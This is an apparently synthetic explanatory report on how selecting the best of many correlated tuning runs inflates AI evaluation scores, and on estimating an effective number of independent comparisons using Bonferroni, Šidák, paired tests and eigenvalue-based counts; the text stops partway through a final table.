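# Estimating the effective number of independent comparisons when tuning AI systems

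## Why does the best of many runs look better than it is?

Developers of AI systems usually test many versions before choosing one. They vary the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), the wording of the prompt, the random seed (which controls chance events in training), and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some point in training). They score each combination on the same evaluation set, a fixed collection of test questions or tasks called items, and keep the combination that scores best, called the selected system. Each evaluated combination is a run, and all the runs together are a sweep.

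The winner's score is usually too high, because every score mixes ability with luck and a developer who takes the highest of many scores selects partly for luck. This is an instance of the multiple comparisons problem, and the standard corrections for it take the number of comparisons as an input. That number is hard to state for a sweep, because a hundred runs that succeed and fail on much the same items give fewer than a hundred separate chances to be lucky. The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent runs that would give the same selection effect as the correlated runs the developer made.

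### The noise in one score

Suppose a system with a true accuracy of 70% is tested on an evaluation set of 1,000 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the true accuracy is the average over that population. A different draw of 1,000 items would give a somewhat different score. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy) is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. The score lands between 68.5% and 71.5% about two times in three, and misses the true accuracy by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty.

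*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The 1.45 points cover both, provided the model answers each question once. Averaging repeated answers reduces the prediction noise, but only a larger set of questions reduces the data noise. The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. When several questions concern the same passage of text, it can greatly understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found a standard error three times the naive one.

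These margins are wide compared with the differences developers care about. The *evalci* paper (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, notes that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise, even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

### How much luck the best run collects

Suppose a developer makes several runs, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70%, and the errors in their scores are independent, as if each run were tested on its own fresh draw of 1,000 items. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest score is more likely to be too high.

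To calculate the size of the excess, we can write each score as 70 + 1.45 × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If Φ(z) is the chance that one draw falls below z, then the chance that all m independent draws fall below z is Φ(z)^m. For any given z, this probability shrinks as m grows, so the highest draw tends to be larger when there are more runs. The mean of the highest draw is the expected excess in standard errors, and multiplying it by 1.45 converts it to points.

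| Independent runs, all truly at 70% | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points | Expected winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 70.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.7 | 74.7% |

A developer who reports the best of 1,000 interchangeable runs should therefore expect a score of almost 75% for a 70% system. This expected excess is called selection inflation, or the winner's curse. It grows more slowly as runs are added. The first ten runs add 2.2 points, while going from 100 runs to 1,000 adds only 1.1.

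Adding evaluation items reduces the inflation, but slowly. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study the same effect on public leaderboards and prove that, among equally good competitors, the leader's inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. By that rule, limiting the expected excess of the best of 100 independent runs to 1 point would take about 13,200 items instead of 1,000.

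Real runs differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case that in effect splits the winner's lead over the average run according to how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences. If the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the noise, the best of 100 runs should lead the average by about 5.1 points. Half of that lead, about 2.6 points, is real, and the other half is luck.

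Selection can bias a result even with a single run, so counting runs alone would not reveal the bias. In an example from the same paper, a change truly makes a system worse by one standard error, and the developer keeps it only if the system scores better than before. When the developer keeps it, the measured effect is too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average, or 2.2 points in the running example.

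### Local and global p-values

Developers usually want to claim that the selected system is better than what they had before. Suppose the existing system has a known accuracy of 70% and a new run scores 73%, about two standard errors higher. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if there is no real improvement. For a run chosen in advance, it is about 0.02, which is called the local p-value. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the run counts as an improvement.

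If the run was the best of 100, the relevant quantity is the global p-value, the chance that the best run looks at least this good when none is a real improvement. Each independent run stays below 73% with probability 0.98, so all 100 stay below it with probability 0.98 to the power 100, or 0.13, which makes the global p-value 0.87. A score of 73% looked like fair evidence of progress when treated as a single run, but a developer should expect the best of 100 runs to score at least that high even if none is a real improvement.

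False positives build up quickly by the same arithmetic. If there are no real effects, the probability that 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce no false positives is 0.95 to the power 20, or 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 64%. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false claim among a stated set of comparisons the family-wise error rate.

In practice the baseline's accuracy is also an estimate, and the sound comparison is the paired difference, which subtracts the baseline's score from the run's score on each item. Miller recommends it because the same items tend to be hard for both systems, and subtracting cancels that shared difficulty. Pairing narrows the margin of error on any one comparison, but it doesn't correct for selection. Subtracting the same baseline from every run leaves their order unchanged, so the winner's score is still expected to overstate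 its true performance by the same amount.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni correction, the oldest, uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. If a developer makes m tests and accepts a run only when its local p-value is at most t, the chance of at least one false positive is at most m × t. Setting t = α/m keeps that chance at or below α. For 20 tests at an overall 5%, a run needs a local p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Equivalently, multiplying the smallest local p-value by m and capping the result at 1 gives an upper bound on the global p-value.

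The Šidák formula replaces the bound with an exact calculation. If the m tests are independent and there is no real improvement, the chance of no false positive at threshold t is (1 − t)^m, so the family-wise error rate is 1 − (1 − t)^m. Setting this rate to α and solving for t gives a threshold of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is 0.00256 for 20 tests at α = 0.05.

The Šidák formula assumes that the runs are independent, and its threshold can be too lenient when good luck in one test goes with bad luck in another. Bonferroni's bound holds however the runs depend on one another. The two thresholds are almost identical, so the choice between them matters far less than the number of runs, m. In the running example, a single test at the 5% level requires a score of 72.4%. With Bonferroni's correction, the required score rises to 74.1% for 20 runs, 74.8% for 100 and 75.6% for 1,000.

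Many fields have moved to a milder standard, the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, define it as the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. For a tolerated rate q, their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, and accepts the first k results. They apply it to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 admits three results, and the new procedure adds a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095.

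That leniency suits a researcher who is screening many candidates and can accept a few false positives on the shortlist. It is a poor fit for a tuning sweep that ends in one system and one claim, because an acceptable share of errors across a list doesn't guarantee that the top item is a real improvement. Benjamini and Hochberg give the choice of a single treatment from several competing against a standard as a case where family-wise control matters. When no run is a real improvement, the two rates are equal, because any claim is then false.

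### Inflated scores and false claims

An inflated score and a false claim of improvement are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Suppose a developer applies Bonferroni's correction for 100 runs, and a run with a true accuracy of 73% passes. The claim of improvement over 70% is correct, but the run had to score at least 74.8% to pass, so the published score is at least 1.8 points too high. A stricter threshold makes this inflation worse, because a modest improvement then needs more luck to pass.

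With a very large evaluation set of 100,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.15 points, and the best of 100 equally good, independent runs scores less than 0.4 points above its true accuracy on average. Few readers would mind an error that small, but the chance that at least one of the 100 runs passes an uncorrected 5% test is still above 99%, so a developer could announce an improvement where none exists.

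There is also the question of whether the corrected number should describe the selected system or the procedure that selected it. The selected system is the particular run that the developer will report or deploy. The procedure includes both the search and the final choice, and would return a different system if the developer repeated it on new items. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the retrospective question of which candidate looked best on the items used in the search from the operational question of what performance to expect on fresh data if the same tuning rule ran again with the same budget. The two questions coincide when there is no search.

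In the earlier example of 100 runs of varying quality, the systems that the tuning procedure returns over many repetitions have an average true accuracy of about 72.6%, but one sweep might return a system at 71.5% and the next a system at 74%. Somebody comparing two tuning methods, or planning to retune every month, needs the average, while somebody about to deploy a system needs the true accuracy of that system. The winner's own score measures neither, and Zhang and colleagues found it too high by roughly 1 to 3 points on average against their reference values.

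### What to count

In *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (2000), David Jensen and Paul Cohen traced three familiar failures of learning algorithms to a single mechanism. The failures were choosing the wrong variable to split the data on, overfitting (adding parts to a model that only fit noise), and oversearching (searching more widely but ending with a worse model). In each, the algorithm scores many candidates and takes the maximum, then errs by treating that maximum as if it had scored only one candidate. The remedies they discussed included Bonferroni's adjustment, randomization tests (which rerun the search on data with the real pattern scrambled), and cross-validation (which scores each candidate on data held back from fitting it).

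To apply Bonferroni's adjustment to a modern sweep, a developer has to choose m, the number of comparisons. Using the number of runs is safe, but the runs are far from independent. They often share a base model, and all are tested on the same items. Wang finds that models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions, and Miller expects positive correlation even between unrelated models. Two independent runs with 70% accuracy would disagree on about 420 of the 1,000 items. If two neighbouring checkpoints disagree on only 50, only those 50 items can make their scores differ.

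SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks, had 173 leaderboard entries when Xu and colleagues examined it, with two systems tied for first at 79.2%. If all the entries had been equally good and independent, the leading score would have been about 4.9 points too high. Xu and colleagues estimated the actual excess at 0.9 points. It is smaller partly because most entries are truly weaker than the leaders and had no real chance of the top score, and partly because the entries were tested on the same tasks.

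Overestimating the number of independent comparisons makes real improvements easier to miss. A run with a true accuracy of 73% would pass a test at the 5% level about two times in three if tested alone, but only about one time in ten as one of 100 runs under Bonferroni's correction. If luck raised the best score among those 100 runs only as much as it would among 15 independent ones, the appropriate accuracy threshold would be lower and the same run would pass about one time in four.

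## What is an effective number of comparisons, and is there only one?

Selecting the winner of a sweep raises the chance of a false claim and inflates the winner's score. The effective number of comparisons depends on which of these effects the developer wants to match, and the two numbers can differ several-fold for the same sweep.

### Matching the global p-value or the expected maximum

The more common definition inverts the Šidák formula, global p = 1 − (1 − local p)^N. If the runs are positively correlated, putting the actual number of runs in place of N makes the right-hand side too large, but some smaller N makes the two sides equal. Solving for that N gives:

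effective number = ln(1 − global p) / ln(1 − local p)

Fifty copies of the same run either all pass a threshold or all fail it, so the global and local p-values are equal and the effective number is 1. Fifty independent runs have an effective number of 50. When both p-values are small, the effective number is close to the global p-value divided by the local one, a ratio known as the trials factor. For example, with a local p-value of 0.003 and a global p-value of 0.05, the effective number is 17.1 and the trials factor is 16.7.

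This definition is somewhat circular because it takes the global p-value as an input, and a developer who already has the global p-value doesn't need a count to correct the result. The effective number saves work only if a value found at one threshold, or for one sweep, can be reused for another.

The other definition matches the winner's expected score. A developer takes the expected excess in standard errors and finds how many independent draws from a standard normal distribution would have that expected maximum. A winner that is 1.54 standard errors too high on average gives an effective number of 10, because 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, gives an approximation for the expected maximum of N draws:

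(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. For N = 200, the formula gives 2.77, and the exact value is 2.75. Pav studies investors who test many trading strategies on past data and keep the one with the best Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability). People in finance have long treated this as a problem of counting trials, and *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) warned that ignoring the number of trials leads to over-optimistic expectations of performance.

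### Two hundred runs correlated at 0.8

Suppose a developer makes 200 runs, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores them on the same 1,000 items. The scores of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8, so a sample of items that raises one run's score above 70% usually does the same for the others. Two such runs disagree on about 84 of the 1,000 items, compared with 420 for independent runs. This correlation is plausible for related models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports average correlations between 0.66 and 0.86 in 12 families of sibling models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

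Because all the correlations are equal, each score can be split into a shared part and a private part:

score = 70 + 1.45 × (√0.8 × S + √0.2 × P)

S is one standard normal draw shared by all 200 runs, and P is an independent draw for each run. The squared weights, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1, so each score still has a standard error of 1.45 points. Any two runs share only S, so their correlation is 0.8.

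S moves all the scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which run wins. The winner is simply the run with the largest P. Pav uses the same property to turn an equally correlated search into an independent one without changing the winner, and thinks the equal-correlation model may describe many strategy searches better than independence does. Over repeated draws of items S averages zero, so the winner's expected excess comes entirely from the private part:

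selection inflation = standard error × √(1 − correlation) × expected maximum of 200 draws

This is 1.45 × √0.2 × 2.75, or about 1.8 points. If the 200 runs were independent, it would be 1.45 × 2.75, or about 4.0 points. The shared part still affects the accuracy of the winner's score, since it shifts all 200 scores by about 1.3 points in a typical draw of items. But it would shift the score of a single run chosen in advance by the same amount, so selection doesn't cause this shift.

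The expected excess is 1.23 standard errors. The expected maximum is 1.16 for five independent draws and 1.27 for six, so by this definition the 200 runs are equivalent to about 5.6 independent ones.

If S has a known value s, the runs are independent, and each stays less than z standard errors above 70% with probability Φ((z − √0.8 × s)/√0.2). Raising this to the power 200 gives the probability that they all do. Averaging that probability over the possible values of s and subtracting the result from 1 gives the global p-value, which is the chance that at least one run exceeds z. A computer can evaluate the average quickly, and Yang and Chen use an integral of the same form. For the 200 runs, the calculation gives the following results.

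| Global p-value | Winning score at that level | Local p-value of that score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.8% | 11% | 6 |
| 5% | 74.0% | 0.32% | 16 |
| 1% | 74.9% | 0.040% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0025% | 40 |

At a global p-value of 50%, the effective number is close to the 5.6 found from the expected maximum, because both describe a typical winner. The effective number is much higher in the lower rows, which describe unusually lucky winners.

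Using a count for the wrong purpose causes errors. If the developer puts 5.6 into the Šidák formula to set a 5% threshold, the actual chance of a false claim is about 11%. If the developer instead uses 16 to estimate selection inflation, the estimate is 2.6 points, and subtracting it lowers the winner's score by 0.8 points too much. Even a count designed for expected maxima may not fit every sweep. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) links a count based on eigenvalues to the growth of the expected maximum, but doesn't claim that this count describes extremes for every pattern of correlation.

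### Why the number rises with the threshold

When one of two correlated normal scores exceeds a threshold, the other is less likely to exceed it too if the threshold is more extreme. For two of the 200 runs, if one scores above 70%, the other has an 80% chance of doing so too. If one lands in the top 5% of its possible scores, the other has about a 49% chance of landing in its own top 5%. For the top 0.1%, the chance is only about 26%.

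A little luck in the shared part can make every run's score slightly high at once. A score three or four standard errors too high usually also needs good luck in the private part, which the other runs don't share. False positives are therefore more independent across runs at a high threshold. If the threshold kept rising, the effective number would eventually approach 200, as it would for any correlation below 1, though the table shows that it is still far below 200 at 0.1%. Physicists see a related pattern when they scan a continuous range, where the trials factor grows with the significance of the result.

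A developer who calculates the effective number of comparisons at one threshold therefore can't safely use it at a stricter one. If they used the figure of 16 from the 5% level in a test meant to have a 0.1% chance of a false claim, the chance would be about 0.2%.

Geneticists have tested whether one effective number of comparisons works at every significance threshold. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions in their DNA, called markers. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so tests on nearby markers are correlated. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used 359,491 markers from about 3,000 people, none of them selected for a disease. They randomly labelled half the people as patients and the rest as healthy, so any apparent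 association was due to chance. They then tested every marker, recorded the smallest p-values, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times.

If a single effective number n holds at all thresholds, the smallest p-value must follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and n, which is the Šidák formula written as a probability distribution. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto let the first parameter vary, they got 0.97. With 10,000 repetitions they could detect the difference from 1, but the distribution with the first parameter fixed at 1 still fitted well. At the 5% level the effective number was 227,838. They nevertheless thought the effective number, "if it exists", depends on both the threshold and the type of analysis. On the same data, an eigenvalue-based estimate that works well for studying population structure gave only 33,279.

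Later results are mixed on whether one number is enough. *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory* reports an excellent fit for one number, 947,109, across 1,000 simulated traits and about 6.5 million variants. But *Rapid and Accurate Multiple Testing Correction and Power Estimation* (Han, Kang and Eskin, 2009) cites two earlier studies in which the number changed with the p-value level. *Estimation of a significance threshold for epigenome‐wide association studies*, which covers five datasets of chemical marks on DNA, found that the number from the 5% level did not closely match the number from a fitted Beta curve. In one of the five, the Beta curve for independent tests fit the smallest p-values poorly, and the errors had no consistent direction. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* notes that theory does not guarantee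 the one-number assumption, and that false positives can increase when it fails.

A tuning sweep is probably a harder case than a genome. Markers far apart on the genome are nearly independent, so a scan has very many separate chances for a fluke. Even a global p-value of 50% therefore requires an extreme local result, and lowering it to 5% raises the threshold by only about half a standard error. In the 200-run sweep, the same change raises the threshold by 1.5 standard errors, from a region where the runs mostly move together to one where they often don't. The shared part also connects every run to every other, no matter how many the developer adds.

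### Comparing each run with a baseline

So far we have assumed that the baseline's accuracy is known to be 70%. The effective number of comparisons changes when the developer has only a score for the baseline and tests paired differences instead.

Suppose the baseline also has a true accuracy of 70%, and its score has a correlation of 0.8 with the score of each run. It has the same shared part S and its own private draw, P₀. Subtracting its score from a run's score leaves:

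paired difference = 1.45 × √0.2 × (P − P₀)

Subtracting P₀ removes the shared part. P and P₀ each contribute 1.45² × 0.2 to the variance of a difference, so that variance is 1.45² × 0.2 × 2. Any two differences have only P₀ in common, so their covariance is 1.45² × 0.2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.5.

The factor of 0.2 cancels in that division, so the result is the same for any correlation below 1, provided it is equal for every pair of scores. If the scores correlate at c, the differences have a variance proportional to 2(1 − c) and a covariance proportional to 1 − c, so their correlation is always one half. This holds even when the scores are independent, because every run is compared with the same baseline and looks better when that baseline happens to do badly.

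Repeating the earlier calculation with 0.5 in place of 0.8 gives much larger effective numbers for the same sweep.

| Statistic | By expected maximum | At a 5% global level | At a 0.1% global level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a known 70% | 5.6 | 16 | 40 |
| Paired difference from the baseline | 24 | 75 | 145 |

The expected-maximum column shows that a count means little without the standard error used to compute it. Selection inflation is 1.8 points in both rows, since pairing leaves it unchanged. Those 1.8 points are 1.23 standard errors of a score, which corresponds to 5.6 independent runs, but 1.94 standard errors of a paired difference, which corresponds to 24.

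The paired test is easier to pass than the test against a known 70%, even though its count is 75 rather than 16. The standard error of a paired difference is 1.45 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.92 points. At the 5% level, the best run must beat the baseline's score by 3.2 standard errors, or 2.9 points. Against a known 70%, it needed a lead of 4.0 points. If all the scores were independent, the count would still be 75, but without shared errors to reduce the noise, the standard error would be 2.05 points and the required lead 6.6 points.

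On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang shows that two typical models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the analysis ignores the pairing, and by about 8 points if it accounts for the pairing. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Across many evaluations, Wang finds that the variance of a paired difference is roughly equal to the variance of a single score. For two equally noisy models, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores, lower than the 0.8 this report assumes for closely related runs.

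In 1955, Charles Dunnett published a method for comparing several treatments with one control, often called a many-to-one test. In a trial with independent groups of equal size, the comparisons correlate at 0.5 because they all use the same control group, just as the runs here all use the same baseline. Dunnett's test calculates the threshold directly from the joint distribution of the differences, without first estimating an effective number. For the 200 runs, the required lead is 2.9 points with Dunnett's test and 3.2 with Bonferroni. The difference is small because thresholds rise slowly with the number of comparisons. Even cutting the count from 200 to 75 lowers the threshold by less than 0.3 standard errors.

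The figure of 0.5 does depend on equal correlations, and runs from the same sweep often resemble one another more than they resemble the baseline. Yang and Chen give the general formula. If two runs correlate at w and each run correlates with the baseline at b, their paired differences have a correlation of:

(1 + w − 2b) / (2 − 2b)

Suppose w stays at 0.8 but b is only 0.6, perhaps because the baseline is an older model. The differences then correlate at 0.75, and the effective number at the 5% level falls from 75 to between 22 and 23. But the required lead rises to 3.7 points, because the baseline now shares fewer errors with the runs, which raises the standard error of a difference to 1.30 points.

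Yang and Chen apply this reasoning to leaderboards, where a company may test many versions of a model privately and submit the best. Their reference case is the 27 versions of Llama 4 that Meta tested before one release. With b at 0.5 and a 5% level, they calculate that 27 versions would need the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are. They match thresholds, which is equivalent to matching the global p-value at that level.

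### What to state alongside the number

The effective number of comparisons depends on which score is used, because the same models can be very similar on one score and much less so on another. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 knowledge questions from MMLU and 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K. When all the items were pooled, the median correlation between variants was 0.89. But a leaderboard that weights the two tests equally gives the smaller one much more influence over the noise. GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the variance of the average, and the variants' results were less similar on it, so the correlation of the averaged score was only 0.46. In the 200-run example, a correlation of 0.89 implies a selection inflation of 1.3 points, and a correlation of 0.46 implies 2.9 points.

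The 0.46 also depends on the assumption that anyone repeating the evaluation would draw new questions individually. When Yang and Chen instead redrew whole MMLU subjects, keeping all the questions on a subject together, the correlation of the averaged score rose to 0.92.

The claim being tested matters as much as the score. Yang and Chen's test addresses whether at least one version truly beats the baseline, and a positive result doesn't prove that the submitted version is one that does. Yang and Chen show that the same threshold also limits the chance of certifying a submitted version that is no better than the baseline, averaged over which version the developer submits. Their calculation assumes every version is exactly as good as the baseline. They prove that this is the worst case, because a weaker version is less likely to produce a false winner. A real sweep with many poor runs might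 therefore have a lower effective number, but the developer would need to know which runs were truly poor to use that lower number.

The effective number also depends on which runs are counted as part of the search. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes how a physics student might correct for one scan, the head of a research programme for all its searches, and the head of the laboratory for every experiment there. Each would get a different global p-value for the same result, so Grosso and colleagues consider a global p-value incomplete unless the range of the search is reported with it. A developer must likewise decide whether to count last month's abandoned sweep on the same items. In the example here, a complete statement would be that the 200 runs of this sweep count as about 75 independent comparisons at a 5% global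 level, for the claim that at least one of them beats the baseline on paired differences over these 1,000 items.

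## How can the number be estimated from how similar the runs are?

The calculations for the 200 runs assumed that every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8. In a real sweep the developer can measure the correlation, because evaluation logs usually record which items each run got right. Suppose two runs have the same accuracy p, as a fraction, and on a fraction d of the items one is right and the other wrong. Then:

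correlation = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

Two independent runs with accuracy p would disagree on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of items. At 70% accuracy this fraction is 0.42, so two runs that disagree on 84 of 1,000 items have a correlation of 1 − 0.084/0.42 = 0.8.

Converting correlations into an effective number is harder. Geneticists and finance researchers have proposed several formulas. For the 200 runs, the common ones give values from 1.6 to 195, while the exact answer at the 5% level is about 16.

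### Agreement among image classifiers

Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years. In theory, such reuse can inflate scores badly, but other researchers who built new test sets for the same tasks found little or no inflation from it. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed that this is because the models are so alike that testing many of them is not much riskier than testing a few.

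"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" compares 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It defines the similarity of two models as the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong. The average similarity across the 2,145 pairs was 0.85, whereas it would have been 0.62 if models with the same accuracies had made their errors independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

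To test whether tuning also produces similar models, Mania and colleagues trained 320 versions of a network with randomly chosen hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They saved ten checkpoints of each version and kept the 1,235 with at least 50% accuracy. These agreed far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. They then ran DARTS, a program that searches for good network designs. Twenty random designs from that search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%. The 20 designs that DARTS scored highest were very slightly more accurate and more alike.

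Similarity figures from different sweeps aren't directly comparable, because two models that are each right 97% of the time must agree on nearly every image. Converting the figures to correlations removes this effect. For the ImageNet models, whose average accuracy is 75.6%, a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The figures for the random DARTS designs correspond to about 0.60. The two groups are about equally correlated, even though pairs of models disagree on 15% of images in the first group and 2.5% in the second. If 66 equally accurate models had a correlation of 0.59, selecting the best would inflate its score about as much as selecting the best of nine independent models.

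### Similarity covers

Mania and colleagues also used similarity to bound the probability that at least one of k scores differs from its model's true accuracy by more than a margin ε. The union bound, the inequality behind Bonferroni's correction, adds up the probabilities for each model separately, which makes it looser than necessary when the models are similar. If one model's score is close to its true accuracy, a second model that agrees with it on almost every image is very unlikely to have a badly inflated score, because the two can differ only on the few images where they disagree.

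A similarity cover is a set of reference models, real or hypothetical, that stands in for all the models in a search. Every model in the search must have two references that each agree with it on at least a fraction η of images, one reference at least as accurate as the model and one no more accurate. Let N be the size of the smallest cover and n the number of images. For models fixed in advance, Mania and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one miss larger than ε is at most:

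2N × exp(−nε²/2) + 2k × exp(−(nε/4) × ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η))))

In the first term, N acts as an effective number. The second term still contains the full count k, but it shrinks quickly as η approaches 1, so near-duplicate models add almost nothing to it. With 50,000 images and a margin of 1 point, each model adds about 0.25 if η is 0.85, but less than two trillionths if η is 0.99.

The inequality is too loose to use directly on ImageNet, because the first term is already 0.16 when the cover has a single model. Mania and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities numerically from the pairwise similarities. If every model is 75.6% accurate, the plain union bound allows 257,397 models before the chance that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%. Allowing for a similarity of 0.85 raises that number about fourfold. For the DARTS designs, the increase was 9.9-fold for the random 20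 and 12-fold for the top 20.

A fourfold increase in the number of models corresponds to only a small gain in precision. For the same 257,397 models, dividing the count by four would narrow the guaranteed margin from 1 point to about 0.95 points.

The gain is modest partly because the calculation uses only pairs of models. Mania and colleagues also tried a stronger assumption, that all the models get the easy images right and err independently on the rest, which raises the allowed number to about 100 million. They acknowledge that real models don't err independently on the harder images, but they think the real limit is probably higher still.

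The theorem also covers a developer who chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, but the number of models must then include every model that earlier scores could have led the developer to try. With k rounds of testing, that can be as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) models, and the bound improves on the standard one only if a comparatively small cover represents them all.

### Language models that miss the same questions

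In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different makers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure.

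One pair of models from different companies chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer can't safely infer similarity from model names and has to measure it.

The score records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so selection inflation depends on the correlation between those marks and not on which wrong answer a model gives. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families that judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs relate. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures are not comparable with Kohli's, because they are based on how far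 each forecast was from the outcome, and most forecasters miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Runs from one sweep usually have more in common than models from different companies. The sibling models that Yang and Chen studied had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.86.

Kohli converts the mean correlation to a count with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

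effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

For the nine judges, Kish's formula gives 2.18. This count suits a panel that votes or averages, because averaging cancels the errors specific to each judge and leaves the shared ones. When the best of nine runs is selected, the only errors that affect which one wins are those specific to each run. Nine equally good runs with a correlation of 0.39 would inflate the winner's score as much as about five independent runs. For the 200 runs, Kish's formula gives 1.25, while the estimate based on the expected maximum is 5.6.

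Even for panels of judges, the count depends on its purpose. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 judges with human labels on three language tasks. Based on right-or-wrong errors, the panel was worth about two votes. It matched the true spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item would. A third count, based on how varied the judges' errors were, gave 4.2 to 6.5.

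### From eigenvalues to a count

The correlations among k runs form a k-by-k table called a correlation matrix. Its k eigenvalues add up to k and describe how the variation divides among k separate patterns. If the runs are independent, every eigenvalue is 1. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is k and the rest are zero.

The patterns often have a recognisable meaning. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the largest eigenvalue of a ten-judge panel's error correlations was 2.92, or 29% of the total. Its pattern closely followed how many judges got each item wrong, so it mainly reflected item difficulty. The pattern for the second eigenvalue, 1.45, separated judges that compared two answers from judges that rated answers on a scale.

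In the 200-run example, the shared part of the scores produces one eigenvalue of 1 + 199 × 0.8 = 160.2. The other 199 eigenvalues are each 0.2.

Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, describe four formulas that geneticists use to turn eigenvalues into an effective number of tests. Each is named after the researchers who proposed it. Writing λ for an eigenvalue, they are:

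- **Cheverud–Nyholt:** 1 + (k − 1) × (1 − Var(λ)/k), where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues.
- **Li–Ji:** each eigenvalue of 1 or more counts as one test, and the fractional part of every eigenvalue is added to the total. An eigenvalue of 160.2 therefore counts as 1.2.
- **Galwey:** (Σ√λ)² / Σλ.
- **Gao:** the number of eigenvalues, starting from the largest, needed to reach 99.5% of their total.

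A fifth formula, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Physicists and neuroscientists use it to measure how many dimensions a set of data effectively has, and Nikolopoulos uses it to count trading strategies.

The table below shows the count each formula gives for the 200 runs. The third column is the score a run would need if the developer used that count in the Šidák formula to set a 5% threshold. The last column is the chance that at least one run would pass that threshold if none really improved on the known 70%.

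| Method | Effective number | Required score | Actual chance of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 195 | 75.0% | 0.7% |
| Cheverud–Nyholt | 73 | 74.6% | 1.6% |
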